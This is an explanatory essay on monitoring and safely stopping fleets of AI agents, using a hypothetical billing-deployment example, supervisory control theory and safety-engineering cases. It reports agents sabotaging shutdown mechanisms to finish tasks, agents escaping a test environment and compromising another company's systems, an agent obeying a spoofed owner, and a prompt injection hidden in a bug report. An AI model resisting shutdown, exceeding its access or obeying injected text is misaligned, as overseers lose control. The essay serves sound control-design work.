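# Monitoring and Safely Shutting Down Fleets of Autonomous AI Agents

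## What an agent fleet is and what it means to stop one

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so to affect anything else it needs tools, such as a command that opens a file, a program that runs tests, or an account that can send e-mail. Engineers call the ordinary software around the model its harness. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool (a tool call), the harness executes the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting loop, in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome, and repeats. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent. By "plan" they mean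 only that the model produces text that would pass for planning if a person had written it.

A model's text changes nothing by itself. When a model "sends" an e-mail, it outputs a request, and the program that holds the e-mail account sends the message (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) likewise locates the irreversible consequences at the tool call, the only way an agent's reasoning can affect anything outside the model. This helps anyone who wants to stop an agent, because even an opaque model acts through conventional software, which can refuse its requests.

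Agents can also start other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. Two agents that run on the same model with the same instructions may still behave differently, because each has its own context, which is the text it has read so far. A fleet is all the agents that one operator runs, including any sub-agents they start. Connected agents were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another. Coding tools were the exception, and already started sub-agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

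### A fleet of 120 agents

A hypothetical company uses 120 agents to maintain its software. They work in 6 groups of 20, and each group maintains one part of the company's systems. Group 3, for example, maintains the billing system. Every agent has five tools. *Read* opens source code, logs and bug reports. *Test* runs the company's test programs. *Write* saves a change to the shared code, *deploy* installs a new version on the live servers that customers use, and *message* sends text to people and to other agents. Each group has a supervisor, a component that permits or refuses actions, and one fleet supervisor oversees the six group supervisors.

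Each agent makes 100 tool calls an hour, so the fleet makes 12,000 an hour, or 200 a minute, not counting the sub-agents' calls. A person who needed ten seconds to judge a call would get through 360 in an hour, so the company would need 34 people reading without a break. Software therefore has to do most of the work of monitoring calls and refusing them. If a stop order takes one minute to reach the agents, about 200 more calls go through.

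### Four things that stopping can mean

Perez objects to the idea, suggested by terms like "stop button" and "kill switch", that a single act takes a machine from running to not running. The objection seems reasonable for agents, since someone who reports that an agent has stopped may mean any of the following:

| What has ended | What the operator can observe | What may still go on |
|---|---|---|
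| The model's output | The harness sends the model nothing, and no new text appears | Tool calls in progress and programs that the agent launched |
| The agent's process (its running program) | The operating system no longer lists it | Sub-agents, scheduled tasks and jobs on other machines |
| The agent's access | Its passwords and digital keys no longer work | Jobs that other services accepted earlier, and separate keys that the agent obtained or passed on |
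| The work it set in motion | Every service that could still act on the agent's behalf confirms that it will not | Nothing new, though past effects remain |

Suppose an agent in group 3 finishes a change to the billing code and calls *deploy* at 14:00. The deployment service checks the agent's permission, accepts the job, installs the new version on one server and schedules the other 39 for 14:30. At 14:10 an employee notices that the first server is charging some customers twice and orders the agent to be stopped. The model has stopped producing text by 14:11, the process has ended by 14:12, and the company has revoked the agent's key by 14:13. A dashboard that tracked these facts would show the agent as stopped. But the deployment service checks permission only when a job arrives, so at 14:30 it installs the faulty version on the other 39 servers.

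*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) centers on a similar case. Before the shutdown, an agent leaves a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the agent's token (its digital key) and sees the process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and a remote worker can pick it up and turn the reservation into a real effect, much as a hold on a bank card becomes a charge. In the paper's tests, two runs that relied on cancellation alone let an already scheduled action through. So did a run that withdrew the agent's authority at its source but didn't block the action at the receiving service. Two runs that took both of these measures rejected the action. The test suite is small and involves no real provider, so it shows how the failure can happen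 but not how often it happens in working fleets.

In these cases, a stop prevents the effect only if it arrives before the action is final. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, calls the moment when a tool can no longer take its action back the commit point. Examples are when a mail server has accepted an e-mail for delivery or a request has captured a payment. After the commit point, the company can refund the customers and reinstall the old version, but the customers have already been charged. If the action has crossed into another organisation, the company cannot reverse it alone, and Reid and colleagues observe that recourse then runs at "human or legal speed".

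Off-the-shelf software does not reliably maintain this distinction. Khan tested six widely used frameworks, the packages developers use to build harnesses, and compared their pause, cancel and timeout functions with what an operator would expect from their names. None fully met those expectations. In some, a tool completed its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

The opposite mismatch, in which a model keeps producing text while the harness refuses all its calls, is less harmful and does little except run up a bill. Ending the work therefore matters most to the people an agent might harm. It is also the hardest to confirm, because the evidence is spread across the services the agent has used. An operator also cannot simply cancel everything. In Zhu and Wang's example, one worker serves two separate authorities, and deleting it would destroy valid work unrelated to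 the shutdown. Similarly, if groups 3 and 4 share a test server, stopping group 3 should leave group 4's tests running.

### Monitor, supervisor and stop controller

Different components would have helped at different moments that afternoon. A monitor observes and reports but cannot block actions. One that compared charges with orders might have raised the alarm at 14:02 instead of 14:10. The supervisor could have refused the *deploy* call at 14:00, for instance because nobody had approved that version. Unlike an orchestrator, which is itself an agent and hands out work, the supervisor does not choose the agent's goals or plans. The stop controller carries out a shutdown once a person, or a rule that people set beforehand, has ordered it. It would have ended the process, revoked the key and cancelled the job scheduled for 14:30. It is meant to leave the activity in a safe state, where the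 activity can remain without causing the harms that the company has analysed.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a similar division of labour for agents under test. Lu's shutdown controller works from records of everything that each agent has started, delegated or scheduled. It has to handle awkward dependencies, such as a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Killing the agent before that program would start new work. The same division also applies to a company with live customers, although the company has no reason to let a misbehaving agent continue in a contained environment in order to watch it, as testers sometimes do.

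All three components must lie outside the agent's reach. A rule written into the agent's instructions, such as "never deploy without approval", is only a request to the model, as *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) puts it. Operators do write rules this way, and it is easier, but the rule then sits in the same text as whatever else the model reads. If a stranger hides the sentence "deploy this immediately" in a bug report that one of the company's agents reads, the model has to weigh that sentence against the rule.

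Experiments give no reason to rely on agents obeying a request to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent agents a standard signal to keep out of a system or to halt in the middle of a task. Compliance depended on the model and was weaker once the task was under way, so Munirathinam concluded that reliable stopping "needs enforcement, not a request". Perez cites a far larger experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over the user's. Perez warns that these staged dilemmas show that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common. Agents can also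 obey too readily. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Obedience is still worth testing and improving. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests it by inserting a shutdown request, whose source the agent can verify, into recordings of ordinary tasks and observing whether the agent halts. This measures how an agent responds to a request, but an operator also needs a way to stop an agent that does not respond.

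A simpler reason to keep the controls out of the 120 maintenance agents' reach is that the agents maintain software, and the supervisors are software. If the supervisors' rules were in the shared code, an agent with the *write* tool could delete a check while tidying up a slow program, even if it was not attacking the supervisors or resisting shutdown. The monitor's records and the stop controller's list of running jobs need the same protection. The danger is real, since in July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke out of their closed environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

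Researchers disagree about how far outside the agent the control needs to be. Gu and Zhu place the supervisor in a part of the harness that they treat as trusted. Khan wants the gate outside the framework altogether, because the framework's own control flow failed in his tests. In five of the six frameworks, an agent waiting for approval of one action could complete another action from the same step. Khan's position seems safer for a fleet whose harnesses come from outside suppliers. Either arrangement works only if no consequential action can bypass the gate.

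### What a supervisor can and cannot refuse

Engineers who design supervisors call the system under supervision the plant. In the example, the plant consists of the agents and the code, servers and services they act on. Supervisory control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with such gates, divides all events in the plant into controllable events, which the supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable events, which it cannot. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) states this distinction in its standard form.

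A comparable case is a traffic signal at the mouth of a single-lane tunnel, which can hold a car at the entrance but cannot prevent a car inside from breaking down. If a breakdown would be dangerous with a second car close behind, the signal has to hold the second car back while the first is still driving normally, because by the time the first breaks down, the second will already have entered the tunnel.

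In Gu and Zhu's account of an agent, the controllable events are the tool calls that the model proposes, while tool results, human decisions and incidents are uncontrollable. The supervisor decides whether a proposed call is carried out, but it can't prevent the model from proposing it. The harness returns a refusal to the model as an error, and the model may then propose the same call again.

Whether an event is controllable depends partly on how people build the plant. The supervisor could refuse the deployment at 14:00, but nobody could refuse the double charging that followed. The deployment service determined whether the installation on the other 39 servers was controllable. If the service had required the supervisor's permission again at 14:30, the company would have had a second chance to refuse.

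The model is the hardest part of the plant to describe because its behaviour comes from training, not from rules that someone wrote. Engineers call such a part a learned component. With a small rule-based machine, an engineer can list every possible state and check what happens from each. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, so nobody can say in advance everything the company's agents might propose. Some guarantees do not need the list. Gu and Zhu prove theirs for every possible sequence of proposals, provided that their record of what has happened matches the running system and that nothing bypasses the harness. Those conditions are hard to meet with 120 agents that start further agents and leave jobs with outside services. What can an operator promise about stopping a fleet whose agents contain learned components, and what must be true of everything around them for the promise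 to hold?

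## Choosing a safe state for each activity

An operator who promises to stop a fleet safely has to specify the state in which each activity will stop. Engineers choose these states before they build the stop mechanism, because the states determine what the mechanism has to do. arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software, gives a typical requirement that leaves the safe state undefined: after a severe error, the system shuts down gracefully into a safe state to prevent hazardous conditions or data corruption.

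The engineer first lists the possible harms, which for the hypothetical company might include wrong charges to customers, a billing system outage, and the loss or disclosure of customer data. The engineer then lists the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those harms, such as a live server running a version that nobody has approved. A safe state contains none of the listed hazards and lasts without further action by the agent.

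Switching everything off often fails this test. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a proposal for warehouse robots at Amazon, counts a robot that cannot move as a hazard because it may be blocking a route. Similarly, switching off a billing system prevents wrong charges but also stops the correct ones, so the company would hardly consider that state safe.

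### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on, according to *Stop Categories*, a page in the manual of the robot manufacturer Universal Robots. Schneider Electric calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop because a motor without power cannot brake the machine.

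For an agent, the counterpart of category 0 is to end its process and revoke its keys immediately. This suits an agent that is only reading, because stopping it leaves nothing half done. An agent halfway through rebuilding a customer database needs something closer to category 1. The supervisor refuses new work but allows a short list of finishing steps, such as completing the current batch of records. Once those are done, the stop controller ends the process and revokes the keys. In the counterpart of category 2, the harness sends the model nothing more, but the process, context and keys remain so the agent can resume later.

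According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, engineers may use categories 0 and 1 to stop a machine when there is danger, but may use category 2 only for changes of operating mode. The same rule makes sense for agents, because a paused agent whose keys still work can act again after one mistaken command, and its sub-agents may not have paused at all.

The comparison with machines is imperfect. Cutting a machine's power shuts off all its motors, but even an instant category 0 stop at 14:10 would not have cancelled the installation scheduled for 14:30 on 39 servers.

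If the company is stopping an agent because it distrusts the model, the model should not carry out the finishing steps of a controlled stop. The stop controller can do this instead, using its own keys and a list of steps that people wrote beforehand. The controller also needs a deadline, after which it cuts the agent's access even if the steps are incomplete.

Schneider Electric adds that the category depends on the risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. For the fleet, this means choosing a stop for each activity, because the same agent may be reading logs at 13:50 and deploying at 14:00, and the two activities need different stops.

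### The minimal risk condition

A car on a busy road cannot safely stop anywhere, so the designers of automated vehicles have to choose where it stops as well as how. They call the destination the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue, for instance because the car has broken down or left the conditions it was designed for. The term also appears in J3016, which defines the engineering association SAE's levels of driving automation. At the two highest levels, the automated system has to reach this condition without help from a human driver.

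An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out a circularity in J3016, which lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type and extent of the system's own failure. If the condition is whatever state the system can still reach, every system that stops at all has reached it. The essay therefore separates the attainable condition, which is the best the system can manage, from the expected condition, which depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle but not on the automated system. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no system could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets the expectation. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best the system can do, but the system has failed because the car itself could still have driven to the shoulder.

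Regulators have left much of the choice of safe state open. Drafting documents for a United Nations regulation on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, do not prescribe a manoeuvre or an end state. Their examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise the draft, notes that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached its end state in an unsafe place. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to the participating countries on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

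For agents, the distinction suggests defining each safe state by the condition of the code, servers and services, rather than by what the agent or the stop controller can manage. For example, a safe state could be "All 40 servers run an approved version and no installation is pending." If the stop controller loses its list of scheduled jobs, ending the process may be the best it can do, but the company should still record the stop as failed. Such a definition also avoids the problem of the learned component, since anyone can check which version a server is running without knowing the model's internal state.

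The essay concedes that the line between an automated system and its vehicle is hard to draw, and gives a brake actuator as an example. The company has a similar difficulty with its deployment service. If the service cannot cancel a job, that could be a fact about the environment or a fault in the company's design. The company should probably count it as a design fault, because it runs the service and could change it.

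### How a stop order can cause harm

A command to enter a safe state can be unsafe even when that state is the right one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding out how. Thomas (2020) describes its four steps. Analysts first define the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which records who or what gives commands to what, and which reports come back. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be hazardous in some circumstances. Finally, they work out how each could come about. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI systems and explains that analysts can start early enough to influence a design or examine a system already in use.

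An earlier set of slides by Thomas (2013) lists four types of hazardous command: a necessary command that is not given, an unsafe command, an otherwise safe command that comes too early or too late, and one that ends too soon or lasts too long. A stop command can be hazardous in all four ways. In Negri's analysis, a warehouse robot may receive no stop order although a person is within its braking distance. A stop may also last too long because the software has misidentified an object, or end too soon, so that the robot starts moving again while the person is still 0.8 metres away.

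The table applies the same analysis to the *deploy* tool, in particular to an order to halt the billing rollout, which must reach the deployment service as well as the agent.

| Type of unsafe stop | What happens in the rollout | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator ends the agent, but nobody cancels its job, and 39 more servers receive the faulty version | An order to stop an agent also cancels the deployments it started |
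| Given when it should not be | The new version is a repair. An alarm from servers still on the old version halts the rollout, and those servers keep overcharging | The stop rule takes into account which version raised the alarm |
| Too early | The order takes effect after the service has removed the old version from a server but before it has installed the new one | The service halts between servers, never partway through one |
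| Too late | The order arrives at 14:31, when the second batch has begun | The service asks the supervisor for permission again before each batch |
| Ended too soon | The hold lapses when the agent's process ends, and the service retries the job | The hold lasts until a named person lifts it |
| Applied too long | The hold also blocks the corrected version | A person can approve one version while the hold stays in force |

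The last step of STPA is to ask why each of these might happen. Thomas notes that accidents often occur when the controller's picture of the process is wrong. The operator may fail to cancel the job because the dashboard wrongly shows that the agent has stopped. Commands can also be lost or delayed. In one of Negri's scenarios, radio interference blocks an emergency stop, and nobody notices because the robot doesn't have to acknowledge commands. In another, 50 robots share a system designed for 20, and the delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds although no component has failed. Negri proposes that the robot acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds and that the sender repeat an unacknowledged command up to three times. These are design targets that field trials have not yet tested.

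Negri favours STPA because older safety standards assume that designers can specify all behaviour and list all faults in advance, which nobody can do for a learned component. STPA instead starts from the fleet's few commands. Analysts use the four types of unsafe command as prompts, but they still have to think of the circumstances in which a command would be dangerous, so they can't be sure the resulting list is complete.

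### A pull-over that worsened an injury

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her, and stopped. It then drove on about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, dragging her underneath.

The second movement was meant as a safety measure. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over out of traffic and staying put, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should have ended, but a mislabelled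 lane edge in its map led the software to reject that position. The car stopped when its wheel sensors disagreed and the software detected a fault, but the software never recognised that a person was underneath.

Exponent judged that a human driver would probably not have avoided the initial collision either. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

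Either response could have been right after a different collision. The software chose the wrong one because it misdiagnosed this collision, and all 950 copies in Cruise's recall had the same defect. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary.

A stop controller faces a similar choice when the first billing server starts charging customers twice. It can just hold the rollout, or it can also reinstall the old version on that server. If the new version has already changed the format of the billing records, the old one may misread them and add to the damage. Holding first allows some more double charges while somebody checks, but the company can refund those. If the new version were deleting records, a quick reinstallation might be worth the risk. The engineer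 therefore has to compare how much harm each choice would do if the diagnosis were wrong. Automatic repairs should also need the supervisor's approval, like any other action.

### When every vehicle waits at once

In the second case, each vehicle's caution was reasonable on its own. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion.

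Waymo's account omits the number of stalled cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority put it at over 1,500, at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and counted at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

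According to Waymo, the confirmation requests had worked well in smaller outages. This time one cause made many cars ask at once. Some may also have lost contact with the people who could answer, since the outage affected cellular networks too, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the requests in the next power cut, but another shared cause could still produce a surge. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis would cope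 with an earthquake.

The maintenance fleet could stall in the same way. Suppose each of the 120 agents asks a person for approval once in an eight-hour day, and a single reviewer spends two minutes on each request. The reviewer receives 15 requests an hour on average and can handle 30. If a shared test server fails and all the agents ask at once, the last one waits four hours for an answer.

Waiting does little harm if the agents hold nothing that others need. But an agent that keeps the customer accounts table locked while it waits will block everyone else who uses it. "Wait for a person" is therefore a safe state only if it remains safe when all 120 agents are waiting. Before an agent asks, it should finish or undo any half-done step and release its locks. The company also has to decide what should happen if nobody answers.

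### Safe states for the maintenance fleet

The following table gives a safe state for five of the fleet's activities. A branch is a separate version of the code that does not affect customers until someone merges it into the version the company deploys. Migrating a database means moving its records into a new structure.

| Activity | Safe state | Steps to reach it | What cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
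| Reading | The agent has no open connection to the data | End the read, close the connection and revoke the key | The model has already read the data, and may have passed it on |
| Editing a branch | The last saved change is complete, and nothing deploys from the branch | Finish or discard the current save, then lock the branch | Effects of automatic tests that the save set off, if they reached outside systems |
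| Migrating a database | All records are in one structure, old or new, and the running software matches it | Finish or reverse the current batch and check the records. Then complete the migration or restore the old structure | Deletion of data that nobody copied |
| Rolling out a release | Every server runs an approved version, any mixture of versions is one that people have tested, and no installation is pending | Halt between servers, cancel scheduled installations and check the version on each server | Charges and e-mails that the faulty version has already sent |
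| Sending a message | The message is either out of the queue and unsent, or sent and on record | Refuse new messages, empty the queue and look up any message whose fate is unclear | Whatever the recipient has read or done in response |

Killing the agent immediately is enough for reading and nearly enough for editing a branch. The other three activities need a controlled stop that involves services outside the agent. The company can also shrink the last column by changing the activity. In a two-phase rollout, for example, every server first prepares the new version and switches to it only after a second permission, so stopping between the phases changes nothing for customers.

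### Checkpoints, repeatable operations and compensating actions

Engineers have three standard techniques for making these states reachable. One is the checkpoint, a saved record from which work can resume. For an agent, it would include the files, a copy of the database where one is needed, the text in the agent's context and a list of the steps already taken. It does not need a copy of the model's internal state. If a migration fails halfway, the company can restore the copy it made at the start, but it loses any orders placed since then unless it recorded them separately.

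Restoring a checkpoint rewinds only what the checkpoint contains. If an agent saves a checkpoint at 13:00, e-mails a customer at 13:05 and crashes at 13:06, the restored agent has no record of the e-mail and may well send it again. Repeatable operations avoid this problem because carrying them out twice has the same effect as carrying them out once. For example, "set the price to 10 dollars" is repeatable, but "raise the price by 1 dollar" isn't. Engineers can often make an operation repeatable by attaching a unique number to each request, so that the receiving service can ignore duplicates. This also helps when a stop cuts the connection after a request has gone out but before the reply arrives, because it is safe to send the request again even though nobody knows whether the action took place.

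Once an action is past the commit point, only a compensating action can offset it, as a refund offsets a charge. This new action may leave some effects of the earlier one in place, such as an overdraft caused by the charge, and it can fail like any other action. Suppose the first billing server has charged 300 customers twice, and the program issuing the refunds crashes after 180. Restarting it from the beginning would refund those 180 customers twice, unless each refund carries its own number so that repeats can be recognized and skipped.

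Compensation also needs a person or program with the authority to carry it out. If only the agent's key can issue refunds, revoking that key stops the repair as well as the harm. The company should therefore decide in advance who or what will compensate for each action, and provide a separate key for doing so. The order of a fleet shutdown matters for the same reason.

### Actions that leave nothing to return to

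In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that rollbacks and kill switches with preset triggers will be enough. They argue that a rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, and that there may be none for agents that take "consequential and irreversible actions". Preset triggers may miss problems that nobody thought to specify, which an agent may cause in unfamiliar situations.

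The objection is correct that rollbacks cannot undo a double charge, but a safe state need not be an earlier state. A car that stops on the shoulder after a crash is safer there than in traffic, even though the crash hasn't been undone. Similarly, the company can halt the rollout, prevent further charges and start the refunds. The objection therefore applies much more to stops that rely on restoring an earlier state than to stops that prevent further harm. As for the triggers, a person can order a stop for a reason they hadn't foreseen, but this helps only if they notice the problem in time.

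Several design choices reduce the number of irreversible actions. The company can hold outgoing e-mails for ten minutes, during which anyone can withdraw them. It can install a new version on one server and watch the charges before continuing, or keep the old records for a month after a migration. For payments above a certain amount, the supervisor can require a person's approval before the commit point. All of these take time or money, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that oversight can reduce the autonomy that makes agents worth using. The delay and expense seem acceptable when the company applies these measures only to the few calls that cannot be reversed. Most of the fleet's 12,000 calls an hour are likely to be reads, tests and edits, which can go ahead without delay.

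Some cases remain unsolved, including actions that only another organisation can reverse. If an agent sends customer records to a stranger, no later action can make the stranger forget them, and a ten-minute delay before sending helps only if someone notices the message in that time. The analysts may also have left a harm off the list, in which case the state they labelled safe may not be safe.

A safe state is hardest to choose when stopping the activity is itself hazardous. For example, an agent might keep a failing billing server running by restarting one of its programs every few minutes. If the agent stops, billing stops too, however the agent leaves its own files and keys. The activity has a safe state only if a person or a simpler program can take over the restarts. The company has to arrange this before the agent begins, and if it can't, the supervisor should not let the agent take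 the job.

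## Writing the supervisor as a state machine

If a supervisor refuses only calls that are harmful in themselves, it will often refuse too late. The billing agent's *deploy* call looked harmless at 14:00, and the supervisor had no later chance to refuse the rollout. The supervisor therefore has to refuse some calls because of what could happen after them. Given a description of the plant and a list of states it must never enter, engineers can use supervisory control theory to compute which calls to refuse.

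### The plant as a list of states

Ramadge and Wonham, who founded the theory, asked in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) when a supervisor can enforce a given rule. They reduced this question to finding the largest set of event sequences that the supervisor could enforce. Their survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), starts with a machine that is idle, working or down. Starting a job takes it from idle to working, and finishing the job takes it back. A breakdown takes it from working to down, and a repair returns it to idle. This model is a finite automaton, a finite list of states together with the events that lead from one to another. It records the order of events but not how long anything takes.

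After each event, the supervisor determines which controllable events may happen next, but it must always allow the uncontrollable ones. The engineer also marks some states as finished, such as idle for the machine. The supervised plant is nonblocking if, from every state it can reach, some sequence of events leads to a finished state. Without this requirement, a supervisor that refused every controllable event would often count as safe.

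Some rules cannot be enforced. In the single-lane tunnel, if the signal lets two cars in, it cannot prevent a breakdown while both are inside. Ramadge and Wonham express this limit as a condition. Let L be the set of all event sequences that can occur in the plant, and K the set that the rule allows, including every prefix of an allowed sequence. K is controllable if no uncontrollable event can turn an allowed sequence into a disallowed one. In symbols, KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K, where Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events and KΣᵤ contains every allowed sequence followed by one such event.

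If the rule fails this condition, the engineer can tighten it by crossing out states:

1. Cross out every forbidden state.
2. Cross out every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a crossed-out state. Repeat this until there are no more such states.
3. Cross out every state from which the plant can no longer reach a finished state by way of the states that remain.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when neither step 2 nor step 3 changes anything.

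The procedure must end because each round removes at least one state from a finite list. The result is called a fixed point because another round would leave it unchanged. If the starting state is still on the list, the supervisor allows a controllable event only when it leads to a remaining state. If the starting state has been removed, no supervisor can be both safe and nonblocking.

### A release agent worked by hand

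Suppose the company declares a freeze whenever the billing system has an incident, and no release may go live during a freeze. An agent in group 3 has a new version ready. It can start the rollout or hand the job to a person, and the supervisor can block either action. Nobody can prevent an incident or, in this first design, stop a rollout from completing once it has started. The supervisor also doesn't control when a freeze ends. The table shows the state each event leads to.

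| State | *Start* (controllable) | *Hand over* (controllable) | Incident (uncontrollable) | Freeze ends (uncontrollable) | Rollout completes (uncontrollable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready, open | Rolling out, open | Handed over | Ready, frozen | – | – |
| Ready, frozen | Rolling out, frozen | Handed over | – | Ready, open | – |
| Rolling out, open | – | – | Rolling out, frozen | – | Live |
| Rolling out, frozen | – | – | – | Rolling out, open | Live during a freeze |

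"Live" and "handed over" are finished states, and "live during a freeze" is the forbidden one. The engineer crosses out the forbidden state first, then "rolling out, frozen", because the rollout may complete before the freeze ends. "Rolling out, open" is crossed out too, because an incident could trigger a freeze at any moment. The two "ready" states remain, since only *start* leads from them to a crossed-out state, and the supervisor can refuse *start*. Step 3 removes nothing, because the agent can still hand the job over. The resulting supervisor is safe and nonblocking, but it never lets a release start.

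The guarantee covers every possible sequence of events, so the computation does not depend on how likely each one is. This may seem excessive if incidents are rare.

The repetition in step 4 matters when the agent has no way to hand over. Neither "ready" state could then reach a finished state, so step 3 would cross out both. If the agent had to wait for a person's approval before it was ready, step 2 would then cross out the waiting state, because the supervisor cannot block a person's approval. The agent could then no longer ask for approval.

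Gu and Zhu found the same problem in a larger model of a release agent, with tests, a security scan and a human review. Their one-phase rollout never starts either. When they let the supervisor block the reviewer's approval, the computed supervisor blocked it because nobody could ever use the approval. When they treated test results and human reviews as uncontrollable, which is more realistic, no safe nonblocking supervisor existed.

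### A separate step to promote the release

The two-phase rollout described earlier fixes this. Once every server has prepared the new version, the release is "staged". A separate *promote* call makes it live, and the supervisor can refuse that call.

The automaton gains two states, "staged, open" and "staged, frozen", and completing a rollout now leads to one of them. *Promote* leads from "staged, open" to "live", and from "staged, frozen" to "live during a freeze". The engineer again crosses out the forbidden state, but this time only *promote* leads there, so step 2 removes nothing further. Step 3 removes nothing either, because a release staged during a freeze can go live once the freeze ends. The supervisor now only has to refuse *promote* in "staged, frozen".

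It even lets a rollout start during a freeze, since preparing a version breaks no rule on the list. If the company thinks this is dangerous, it can forbid the *start* event during a freeze, a restriction Gu and Zhu build into their model. Forbidding the state "rolling out, frozen" instead would make step 2 cross out "rolling out, open" again, and no release could start. With a two-phase rollout, Gu and Zhu's model has 32 reachable states, and the computation removes only the two forbidden ones.

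The computation therefore showed that the fault was in the deployment service and that a better supervisor rule would not have fixed it. An engineer might well have found this by thinking about a single release. Such a fault is harder to spot in a model with several approvals, locks and services, but the computation would still reveal it.

Nonblocking requires only that a way to finish exists, not that anyone will take it. In the example, the release would stay staged forever if the freeze never ended. The company may want to add an event that discards a staged release, or a deadline after which a person has to decide.

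### Why the result is the most permissive one

From every crossed-out state, either uncontrollable events could lead to harm or the job might never finish. Any other safe nonblocking supervisor must avoid these states too, so it cannot permit anything that the computed supervisor refuses. Engineers call the computed supervisor maximally permissive, and it saves them from comparing many candidate rules. But Ramadge and Wonham warn that a single best supervisor may not exist once the model includes communication delays or simultaneous events. Both occur in a fleet, and Gu and Zhu handle simultaneous proposals by requiring the harness to process them one at a time.

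The supervisor can be much simpler than the plant. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and lets through only the cat or only the mouse, and the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. There are 25 possible combinations of their positions, but the supervisor needs only two states. When one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor locks the other in. Two agents that need the same database table could take turns in a similar way.

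The computing time grows at most in proportion to the number of events times the square of the number of states. This is manageable for one release, but the number of states multiplies with each agent added, much as five rooms and two animals gave 25 combinations. The method also takes the desired behaviour as given, so any gaps in the analysts' list of hazards remain.

### Approvals that are spent by use

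Finite automata are poor at counting. If the harness records an approval as a flag, an agent can deploy a version, read the flag again and deploy a second time. Gu and Zhu therefore model the agent's situation as a Petri net. A Petri net consists of places, which hold marks, and transitions, which take marks from some places and add marks to others. A transition can occur only when all the marks it needs are present.

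In the simplest case, each human approval adds one mark to a place called "approved", and each execution removes one. At any time,

unspent approvals = initial approvals + approvals given − executions.

A place cannot hold fewer than zero marks, so if there are no approvals at the start, executions can never outnumber approvals. Suppose reviewers approve three billing releases and the agents deploy all three. No mark is left for a fourth *deploy* call, so the harness refuses it no matter how the agent words its request. This works for any number of approvals without listing any states, while a finite automaton would need a maximum fixed in advance.

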